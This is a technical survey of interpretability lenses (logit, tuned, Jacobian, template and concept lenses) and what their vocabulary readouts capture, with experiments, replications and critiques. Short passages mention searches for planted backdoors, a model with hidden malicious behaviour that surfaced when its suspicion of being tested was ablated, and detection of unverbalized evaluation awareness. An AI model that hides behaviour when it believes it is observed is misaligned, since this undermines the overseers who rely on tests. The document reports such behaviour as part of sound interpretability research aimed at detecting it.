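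The team also checked some of the lens's results by patching hidden states from a sentiment task into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after patches at early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" after patches at later ones. The lens predicted the layer where the answer switched well in three models. It failed on Llama 3 8B, where the lens's top tokens included "neutral", which was not one of the options.

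*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) examines where in the network predictive information becomes available. It trained affine maps on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models and measured how often the lens's top k predictions included the final token. The paper concludes that the information is present from the earliest layers but misaligned with the unembedding. However, some early hits need no information from the state, because some tokens are so common. Gupta and colleagues found that a fixed list of the ten most frequent tokens would contain Pythia-6.9B's final prediction about a third of the time.

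Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, asked whether models settle on wrong answers later than on right ones. They tracked multiple-choice answers through five models on 11 datasets. The lens's probability for the chosen answer rose sharply at similar layers for right and wrong answers. Wrong answers tended to stabilize slightly later, but the correlation was usually weak. This comparison is fairly safe because they used the same lens for both. It is less safe to say that the model "commits" to its answer at the layer where the readout stabilizes, because the lens may have predicted the choice before the model made it.

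*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the tuned lens to models of protein sequences. It uses KL divergence and the overlap between top tokens to measure how far each layer's prediction is from the final one, a comparison that closely matches the lens's training objective.

### Other uses of the readout

Some studies train another classifier on the tuned lens's scores. *What do your logits know?* measures how much information about an image these scores retain. The researchers showed vision-language models an image, asked whether it contained a certain object, and recorded the lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. Probes trained on these scores recovered much of what the full hidden states contained, including details that the question had not mentioned, so training the translator to predict the answer had not removed those details.

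Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested whether a model's internal states can be used to predict whether its answer is correct. On factual questions, classifiers using tuned-lens features were right 77.5 to 77.9 percent of the time across three Llama models, compared with 77.6 to 78.2 percent for logit-lens features. The tuned lens's closer match to the final output therefore brought no benefit here.

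For some research questions, the correction may remove what the researcher wants to measure. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) asked at which layer adding a vector to the hidden state would change a model's answer. For four of five kinds of question, steering at the layer where the raw logit lens was most accurate worked as well, or nearly as well, as steering at the best layer. Billa's explanation is that steering works when the concept's direction already lines up with the unembedding. The tuned lens found answers two to five layers earlier, but it does so by correcting for misalignment, so an early success doesn't mean that the directions line up.

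*LatentLens* studied what a language model represents at image positions, using four combinations of language model and image encoder. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens increased the share of interpretable readouts by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and did worse in the other three. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's next-token distribution at each position, which may not describe the part of the image at that position.

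## The Jacobian lens: averaging the effect of later layers

The tuned lens learns to match a model's output, which leads it to skip intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic instead measured how small changes to a hidden state affect the model's final states, averaged these measurements over many texts, and used the average in place of the later layers. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

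### From a derivative to a readout

A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, in which each entry gives the rate at which one output of a function changes with one input. For the function f(x, y) = (xy, x + y), the first row of the Jacobian is (y, x) and the second is (1, 1). At the point (2, 3), the first row is (3, 2), so raising x by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.3. At (2, −3), the first row is (−3, 2), and the same change lowers the first output by 0.3. A linear function has the same Jacobian everywhere, but the later layers of a transformer are not linear, so their Jacobian depends on the text.

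A change to the hidden state at position t alters the final state at t and, through attention, the final states at later positions t′. For each pair of positions, backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives during training, gives a d × d matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t) over texts and over positions t and t′ ≥ t

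To read a hidden state, they multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the output layer:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged. Fitting a J-lens takes d backward passes per sequence, but it only has to be done once per model. Each reading afterward requires one matrix multiplication.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the team took derivatives of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readouts noisier. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the published code sums over later positions and skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states have unusual statistics. If all pairs of positions have equal weight, the sum differs from the average only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes.

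A derivative describes small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the entire hidden state. If the later layers computed exactly Jh + c, the lens would return Jh and drop the constant c. The readout is therefore a poor estimate of the model's output. It ranks tokens by how much the state, on average across contexts, makes the model more likely to output them now or later.

In the Mars example, the later layers apply the same quarter turn to every state. The Jacobian of a rotation is the rotation itself, so J_ℓ equals the quarter turn, and the J-lens gives the right word for each concept.

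### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to name a concept and how that prompt uses it. If a prompt asks for the color of the fourth planet, strengthening the Mars direction may mainly raise the score of "red". Few passages of ordinary text ask about a planet's color, so on average across a large corpus, the same change should mostly raise the scores of "Mars" and related words. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians to keep this general effect.

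Averaging can also erase a concept that the model uses in every context. Suppose that in some contexts the later layers turn a state a quarter turn clockwise, sending (x, y) to (y, −x), while in all other contexts they turn it counterclockwise, sending it to (−y, x). The Mars state (0, 1) then becomes (1, 0) in the clockwise contexts, where the model gives "Mars" a probability of 0.73. In the counterclockwise contexts it becomes (−1, 0), and the model gives "red" 0.73. The lens has only one matrix, so its readout of the Mars state is the same in both kinds of context:

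| Share of contexts that turn clockwise | J_ℓ times the Mars state | Lens probability of "Mars" |
|---|---|---|
| All | (1, 0) | 0.73 |
| Three quarters | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 |
| Half | (0, 0) | 0.50 |
| One quarter | (−0.5, 0) | 0.38 |

When the two kinds of context are equally common, the mean map is zero, so the readout is uninformative even though the state determines the model's answer in every context.

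Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a general account of what survives. For any direction v of length 1, they write the length of J_ℓ v as a product:

|J_ℓ v| = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ(v) measures how steady the effect is from one later position to the next, and ρ_c(v) measures how similar it is in different contexts. In the example with equal shares, a(v) is 1 but ρ_c(v) is 0, so the product is 0. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which would require the model to process familiar concepts differently. By the same reasoning, the lens should be more sensitive to lasting features, such as the topic of a document, than to features that change from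 word to word, such as parts of speech.

They also warn that an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians. In four open models, the average differed visibly from the individual matrices in how strongly it stretched vectors along its main directions. But on text they had not used for fitting, the J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random directions, as the theory predicts.

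Much of the average may be noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found that the Jacobians are large mainly between nearby positions and for a few particular positions in a text, and it proposes averaging only the largest ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another refinement, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the results using fitted weights. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched for planted backdoors, the plain J-lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which the J++-lens largely avoided. But the weights are fitted on tasks whose intermediate steps researchers already know, so the J++-lens loses part of the advantage of needing no labels.

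### Three lenses on six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's next token. The sets cover two-step factual questions (multihop), multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages with an unstated theme such as an emotion.

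For each prompt, the team chose one token position and applied all three lenses there. They counted a concept as recovered at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens in at least one layer. They then plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1. Because one good layer is enough, nonsense in the other layers doesn't lower the score.

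| Test | Logit lens | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the intermediate concept | Slightly behind the J-lens on multihop and theme prompts, far behind on the other four sets | Worst; almost nothing on couplets and theme prompts | Best on all six sets |
| Change in output after removing the concept's direction, multihop prompts | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens | Largest |
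| Changing the answer by swapping concepts | Less often than the J-lens | Less often than the J-lens | Most often, on all three model sizes |
| Matching the model's next-token distribution | Better than the J-lens through most of the network | Best at every depth | Worst |

One multihop prompt shows how the readouts differ. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers, but below layer 58 (58% of the model's depth) it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, and "Mars" sometimes appeared further down its list, below likely next words.

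The choice of prompts accounts for some of the tuned lens's low scores. The next token is a line break at the chosen position in the couplets and a period in the theme prompts. A lens trained to predict the next token should rank those tokens highest, whatever else the state contains.

In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens improves on the logit lens only through its constant, b_ℓ. When the team removed the constant, the two lenses' readouts became almost identical. Their directions for the vocabulary tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

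The J-lens predicts the next token poorly, which fits its design because J_ℓ includes effects on all later positions. In the last few layers, all three lenses converge on the model's actual prediction.

With as few as 10 sequences, the J-lens outperformed both the logit lens and the other lens, and more text brought only modest gains. Most changes to how the J-lens was computed, such as holding the attention weights fixed while computing derivatives, also made little difference to recovery.

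### Removing and swapping concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states to test whether the model uses the directions given by each lens. In the J-lens, each token's direction is the corresponding row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The dot product of that row with the hidden state is the token's score before normalization.

In the ablation test, the team removed the component of the hidden state along the intermediate concept's direction and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. On the multihop prompts, removing the J-lens direction produced about twice as much change, in KL divergence, as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

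A swap exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a state and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. If a state contains 3 units of the "spider" direction and none of "ant", the swapped state contains none of "spider" and 3 units of "ant". The team tried this on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Sonnet 4.5 normally answers "8", but after the swap its top answer was "6". Across 50 similar prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that matched the new concept 54 percent of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

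The "spider" direction might contain some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, the team applied swaps at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concept to compute the answer.

They also tested whether the model uses one direction for many purposes. After swapping the direction for "France" with the one for "China", they asked Sonnet 4.5 for the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to those for China. But across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap gave the expected answer in only 76. Doubling its strength raised that to 101. The swap failed most often when the original concept's direction was weak in the state. Number words had the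 weakest directions, and swapping them worked poorly. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions it uses for them differ from those of the number tokens.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran a similar ablation on Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English. They put a false statement in the prompt and removed the direction of the false word. This restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases, while removing a random direction or the direction of an unrelated word never did. They report that directions taken directly from the unembedding matrix also work, so the result is better evidence for using vocabulary directions in general than for the Jacobian correction.

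### A small component with a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a concept's representation the J-lens captures. They recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They approximated the resulting vector with a positively weighted sum of at most 16 J-lens directions. This sum accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

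The team told Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it, and they swapped in a different sport at every token position. Swapping the lens components of the concept vectors put the new sport among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the remainders, which held about 93 percent of the variance, did so in 5 percent. Swapping the J-lens directions themselves succeeded in 88 percent.

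The team scaled every intervention behind these figures to the same size. A component with 6.5 percent of a vector's variance has about a quarter of its length, and the remainder has about 97 percent. Giving both the same length therefore strengthens the lens component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The test shows that the lens component has far more effect per unit of length, but it does not show how much of the concept's ordinary effect comes from each part.

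The lens is not undermined if the directions it favors account for only a small share of the variance in hidden states. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction favored by Jacobian averaging can account for almost none of the variance or almost all of it. This is because the Jacobian measures how later layers respond to a change along a direction, which is different from how much states vary along it.

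The contrast was smaller on two-step questions. The team built a vector for each unspoken intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it. Swapping the lens component, which accounted for roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance, changed the answer in 61 percent of trials, and swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent. When they repeated the remainder swap while holding activations along the concept's J-lens directions at their original values in all layers, it changed the answer in only 6 percent of trials. This suggests that the remainder mostly works by causing later layers to strengthen the same lens directions.

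Some computations bypass these directions, so the model can evidently use a quantity that is absent from the J-lens readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. A swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the team asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

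### Results that the definition partly guarantees

By construction, each J-lens direction raises the score of a particular token on average, so strengthening the "rugby" direction should make a model more likely to say "rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they expected some such relationship. The sports experiment is therefore weak evidence of a special system for reporting thoughts. The 5 percent result for the remainder also follows partly from the method, because the remainder is what is left after removing the directions tied to words.

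The ablation result has a similar explanation. Removing a J-lens direction should change the output more than removing a tuned-lens direction, because the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, while the tuned lens selects them by how well they predict it.

The definition guarantees only that swapping "spider" for "ant" makes "ant" more likely on average, in text that mostly has nothing to do with counting legs. For the swap to change "8" to "6", the later layers must also use the new direction to represent an ant when they look up the number. The two-step swaps, and the finding that they take effect earlier than swaps of the answer, are therefore the best evidence that the J-lens finds concepts the model computes with.

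### An outside review

Anthropic invited outside comments on the study, and one reviewer worked with two students to rebuild the lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They used only 25 sequences and reproduced several of the experiments. The reviewer found the swaps of intermediate concepts the most convincing part of the paper. But on some Qwen prompts, swapping the intermediate concept worked about as well as swapping the answer, so the evidence that the two steps happen in sequence was less clear.

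The review attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later positions. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model seems to retrieve "basketball" as soon as it processes the name. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan" but likely to appear later in the text. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the derivatives to the current position, the lens scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

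The reviewer considered the J-lens more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them. The reviewer was concerned, for example, about the experiment in which removing directions for words such as "fake" brought out hidden malicious behavior. Removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The change in behavior might therefore come partly from the altered text, and not only from the loss of the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

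Other choices, such as the word list, can matter as much as the matrix J_ℓ. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports one test of detecting planted evaluation awareness, in which the median score over four benchmarks rose from 0.531 with Anthropic's word list to 0.717 with a longer one. A score of 0.5 is chance.

### The replication on GPT-2

In independent tests on GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. On GPT-2 medium, it did worse in 22 of 23 layers and virtually tied in the other.

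The replication's main score was the median rank, over 60 prompts, that each lens gave to the token the model predicted next. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, this token typically ranked in the thousands with the J-lens and between 1st and 43rd with the logit lens. This score tests next-token prediction, the one comparison in which Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worst, so the replication's main result agrees with the original paper. The replication did not test whether either lens recovers intermediate concepts.

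A second score measured the probability that each lens, applied at layer 9, gave to the words one to five positions ahead. On GPT-2 small, the J-lens's log probabilities were 8 to 9 nats lower at every distance, and a difference of 8 nats means a probability about 3,000 times smaller. On GPT-2 medium the gap was 5 to 7 nats, and it was wider for distant words than for the next one. This score is harder to reconcile with the method than the first, because J_ℓ includes effects on later positions, which might be expected to help the J-lens predict later words. However, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens predicts the exact words to come. Most words in a text are common ones such as "the", and a lens that gives "ocean" throughout a passage about sharks would predict them badly.

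In the replication, the averaged Jacobian was also sensitive to unusual states. Increasing the fit from 30 sequences to 150 barely changed the results, but leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved the average rank in the early layers from 8,320 to 408. The J-lens still lost the comparison in every layer.

Another variant kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in J_ℓ and beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers. But its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler, and only nine different ones appeared across all 60 prompts. A lens can therefore get a good rank score by always returning common tokens, much as the tuned lens can lower its loss by giving a constant answer.

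The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on many other models, so it is harder to outperform there. No one has tested whether the J-lens would recover intermediate concepts in a model this small.

### The same prompts on open models

Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, provide a more direct check. They ran the six prompt sets on open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, reading every fourth layer from layer 8 onward. For two of the models, these are the median ranks of the intermediate concept on five of the sets, where 1 is best:

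| Prompt set | Qwen-2.5 7B, logit lens | Qwen-2.5 7B, J-lens | OLMo-2 7B, logit lens | OLMo-2 7B, J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 196 | 5 | 38 | 28 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 35 | 1 | 11 |
| Multilingual | 8 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Misspelled words | 77 | 80 | 31 | 3 |
| Rhyming couplets | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The J-lens was far better for multihop prompts on Qwen and misspelled words on OLMo, but the logit lens was better at arithmetic on both models. On Sonnet 4.5, arithmetic was one of the sets where the J-lens had a substantial lead. On the sixth set, passages with an unstated theme, neither lens was much use on Qwen, with median ranks of about 3,000 for the logit lens and 2,200 for the J-lens. These results contradict a general claim that the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts better, since its advantage depends on the model and the task.

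*DANGERLENS* (2026) looks for dangerous content in the hidden states of safety-trained models. Its central contrast was larger with the Jacobian map than with the logit lens at all three model sizes. A larger contrast is useful for detection, but it does not establish that the words in the readout are the right ones.

Mackey and colleagues also compared the averaged Jacobian with the exact one for each prompt. The exact Jacobian gave readouts closer to the model's final output on all three models they tested. The average recovered intermediate concepts better on two of the models and about equally well on Qwen. On LLaMA-3.2 3B, the concept was among the top ten tokens 60 percent of the time with the average and 48 percent with the exact version. This mostly supports the original argument for averaging, that a single Jacobian reflects how a concept is used in one prompt. Arithmetic was again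 the exception, with median ranks of 1, 1 and 3 on the three models for the exact Jacobian and 35, 7 and 7 for the average. This may be because different calculations use the same number in different ways, so its effects partly cancel in the average.

The same study points out that the hidden states a model produces fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. A Jacobian also records how the later layers would respond to changes that lead outside that part, which real text may never cause. Mackey and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, two models can behave identically on all real states and still have different J-lenses. They also showed in a small experiment that modifying a model can change the readout while barely changing the model's output.

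Removing these outward changes made the lens worse, though they had expected it to make the lens cleaner. On Qwen, the share of concepts ranked first fell from 20.5 to 12.7 percent. The J-lens therefore gets part of its accuracy from how the model responds to states that the model may never produce. Training evidently gives that response some useful structure, but the training objective doesn't require this.

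### The unreadable early layers

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations without choosing between them. The early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, because such concepts take several layers to compute. Or the concepts may be there in a form that the lens fails to decode, since J_ℓ has to relate the early layers to the distant end of the network. With more layers in between, the same state can also be transformed more differently in different contexts, and those effects would then cancel in the average.

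Several statistics change at about layer 38. For instance, the readouts become more sharply peaked, and the same top word persists across neighboring positions. But the team computed these statistics with the J-lens, so a flaw in the lens could also produce these changes.

One experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a lens. The team replaced a country's name in ordinary sentences with a blend of two countries' embeddings, varied the proportions, and measured how close the hidden state was to the state for each country alone. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed near the state for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them.

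Something in the model itself therefore changes near the depth where the J-lens becomes readable. The early states may still have content to read, though. A state partway between two countries carries information about both, and when the team used a single country's embedding, that country's name began to appear in the J-lens readout after only a few layers.

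## What a readout in vocabulary tokens leaves out

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens adjust the hidden state differently, but all three then multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U and rank the tokens. This last step has limits that a better adjustment cannot remove. Some directions in the hidden state barely affect the token scores, and many concepts have no vocabulary entry of their own. The top-ranked tokens can also make a model seem to work in English, but they are weak evidence that it does.

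### Directions with little effect on the logits

The matrix W_U stretches each of d perpendicular directions in the hidden state by its own factor, called a singular value. The smaller the singular value, the less the logits change when the state moves a given distance along that direction, and if the value is tiny, they hardly change at all.

Suppose a state has coordinates of 1 and 50 along two such directions, whose singular values are 10 and 0.01. The first coordinate produces a logit vector of length 10, and the second produces one of length 0.5. The ranking of tokens would therefore mostly reflect the first coordinate, even though the second accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the state's squared length.

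Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values in the Llama 2 models and called them "dark". The 13-billion-parameter model has 256 of these directions out of 5,120. Cancedda had guessed that models might keep long-range information there, where it would not interfere with predicting the next token, but the experiments pointed to a different use.

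An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to copy. In that case, many heads attend to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In Llama 2 13B, the feed-forward step of an early layer adds a very large vector at that position, almost entirely in the dark directions. Heads can then attend to the first token without copying much that would affect the logits.

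Removing the dark directions raised the model's prediction loss sharply, even when they were removed only from the first token. Swapping them between texts did not raise the loss as sharply. The swap leaves the first token's state unchanged, because that token comes before everything that differs between the texts. When Cancedda kept the dark directions and deleted a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

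Single neurons can also have a large effect that a projection onto tokens misses. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) examines "entropy neurons" in the last layer, which have large output weights but hardly change the logits directly. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix W_U has about a dozen directions with singular values close to zero, and the entropy neurons write almost only to those directions. If these neurons did nothing, weight decay would probably have shrunk their weights.

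Parts of the hidden state that the unembedding matrix W_U ignores can still affect the output through the final normalization. They add length to the state, so the normalization shrinks everything else, as it does with rogue dimensions. The tokens keep their order, but the gaps between their logits narrow and the model becomes less confident.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalization scale adjust and then holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements were similar. For six entropy neurons, the effect was much smaller with the scale held constant. The usual practice of fixing the scale when splitting up the logits therefore misses most of what these neurons do. They found entropy neurons in five model families, and showed that on repeated text these neurons make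 predictions less confident, which limits the loss when the repetition stops.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found related structure with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. In Gemma 2 2B, about 0.4 percent of the entries at layer 25 lined up with the ten directions that W_U reads least. Some, but not all, of these entries regulate the model's confidence.

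### Information about the context

More recent experiments suggest that Cancedda's original guess was partly right. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, left the first token alone and disturbed the weakly read directions at all later tokens. They gave models a sequence of 64 random tokens, repeated once. A model normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by copying. When they swapped the weakly read parts of the states between sequences over four consecutive layers, Qwen3-8B's copying accuracy fell nearly to zero in many of the layers tested. The effect on Llama 3.1 8B was smaller.

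They then used passages that contradict well-known facts and checked whether the model still preferred the passage's answer to the one it had memorized. For comparison, they asked yes/no questions about cities with no passage at all. This time they shuffled the weakly read parts among the positions of a single text, in layers 20 to 23. As a control, they shuffled directions from the middle of W_U's range, choosing how many so that the damage to ordinary text prediction was the same. The scores are the share of questions on which the model preferred the expected answer:

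| Model and questions | Unchanged | Control directions shuffled | Weakly read directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, false passages (NQ-Swap) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, false passages (ConflictQA) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, cities, no passage | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false passages (NQ-Swap) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, false passages (ConflictQA) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
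| Llama 3.1 8B, cities, no passage | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, the weakly read directions clearly help the model use the passage. The evidence for Llama is weaker. In some of its early layers, the control did more damage than the main intervention, probably because any shuffling disturbs information about word order. Strengthening the weakly read part made both models follow the passage more often, although in Llama the effect weakened when the change was large.

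These results are compatible with Cancedda's swap experiment, which measured average loss on ordinary text. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that this loss changed little in most layers. A model can predict much of ordinary text without looking up a particular fact in the context, so average loss is a poor test of whether these directions matter.

The information can still be measured without translating it into tokens. The team used the share of a state's length that lies in the weakly read directions as a sign that the model is relying on the passage, and combined it with an estimate of how much the model relies on memory. On one summarization test, the combined score found unsupported statements better than the other detectors compared for five of six models.

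The J-lens can in principle pick up some of what the other two lenses miss here, because it accounts for the later layers. But a signal to "use the passage" makes different tokens more likely in each text, so its effects may cancel out when averaged across texts.

A hidden state can also specify a task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors. A function vector is the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector to a hidden state makes a model perform the task, such as forming plurals, without examples in the prompt. Even vectors that worked more than 90 percent of the time gave incoherent lists of tokens when Nadaf projected them through W_U.

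Nadaf also compared steering with the logit lens on 12 tasks and six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, steering with the vector worked although the right answer was almost never among the lens's top ten tokens at any intermediate layer. The lens readings came from prompts with neither the examples nor the vector, so the model may not have computed the answer. However, in the Llama and Gemma models, the readouts on these tasks hardly changed after Nadaf added the vector. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, but none of the decoders tested found it in the other five.

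### Names longer than one token

Even a concept that W_U can express may not appear as a single token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the example of "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The J-lens shows it as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which the user has to connect. On a transcript involving blackmail, the top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext".

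A list of tokens also leaves out how they are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear because the model has recalled that spiders have eight legs, or because the text is a story about eight spiders with injured legs.

The *Global Workspace* paper proposes a template lens for longer names. The researchers chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that stop just before each word would appear. For each word w, they averaged the hidden states at the ends of its passages to get μ_w, and computed a direction

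t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting μ removes what all the passages have in common, and the inverse of Σ reduces the weight of directions along which states vary a lot anyway. If hidden states followed a normal distribution, this formula would approximate the average effect of the state on the probability of the word, which is close to what the J-lens measures. Real hidden states do not follow one exactly.

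The researchers tested the template lens on 126 questions with an unstated intermediate concept. The J-lens did much worse when the concept's name had more tokens, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. The template lens also allows swaps that the J-lens cannot make. When the researchers asked the model for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and swapped the direction for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the directions for the first fragments of the two names did not do this.

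The template lens learns from what typically comes before a word, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the model's final answer instead of the intermediate steps. A few irrelevant words also appear near the top of many readouts, and someone has to choose the vocabulary in advance. A second method, the oracle lens, avoids a fixed vocabulary by training one model to suggest phrases and another to convert them into directions. On average, its phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance in Claude Haiku 4.5's hidden states, after the states were rescaled to have equal variance in every direction.

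*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes the Concept Lens, a method that takes less compute. Given the source prompt, the model completes the tokens that an existing lens ranks highly. If the lens gives "black" on a question about event horizons, the completions may include "black hole". The model then processes each candidate in a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by an unrelated sentence about Paris. Subtracting the usual average from the hidden states at that sentence gives a direction for the candidate. The method ranks candidates by how well their directions match the original hidden state.

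The team tested it on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts with a hidden multi-token concept, using five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. In the figures below, a prompt is a success if the right concept was among the top ten entries in at least one middle layer. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens intended to be more faithful in early layers.

| Method | Average success across models | Range across models when the candidates include the right concept |
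|---|---|---|
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 36.6% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 67.5–80.8% |

Most of the failures happen because the method doesn't propose the right concept. The template lens's fixed vocabulary contained only 25.7 percent of the concepts, which accounts for much of its disadvantage. On the largest model, the methods scored within three percentage points of each other once they all had access to the right concept.

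The Concept Lens takes its candidates partly from the text. Given the source prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time, so a plausible phrase is not evidence that the hidden state contains it. The ranking of the candidates is more informative. When Gong and colleagues replaced the hidden state with one from a paired prompt and kept the candidates and their directions fixed, the ranking shifted toward the other prompt's concept.

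Another experiment tested whether the directions represent whole concepts. Each of 500 single-token words was split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and a direction was derived from the pieces. The closest J-lens direction was that of the original word in 98.0 to 99.8 percent of cases. Averaging the directions of the two pieces gave the original word in at most 66.8 percent.

Swapping one concept's direction for another's moved the new answer into the model's top ten and the old one out of it in 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, depending on the model and lens. The rate was 1.4 to 9.8 percent with the template lens and less than 2 percent with random directions. The prompts do not guarantee that a model uses the intended concept, so some failures may not be due to the method.

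Phrases can express some of the relations that single tokens leave out. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to two puzzles, one consistent and one contradictory. On the contradictory puzzle, the Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements", which no single token could convey. But a list of phrases still does not show how one phrase relates to another.

### English in the middle layers

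When a model is working in a language other than English, the logit lens often returns English words. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues studied this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using the Llama 2 models, whose training text was about 90 percent English. In one task, the model was given four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as "fleur", into Chinese ("花"). They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could directly compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation.

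In the first half of the layers, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent received noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The same happened when the models had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to match the final output, which is Chinese, so it would tend to hide an English stage.

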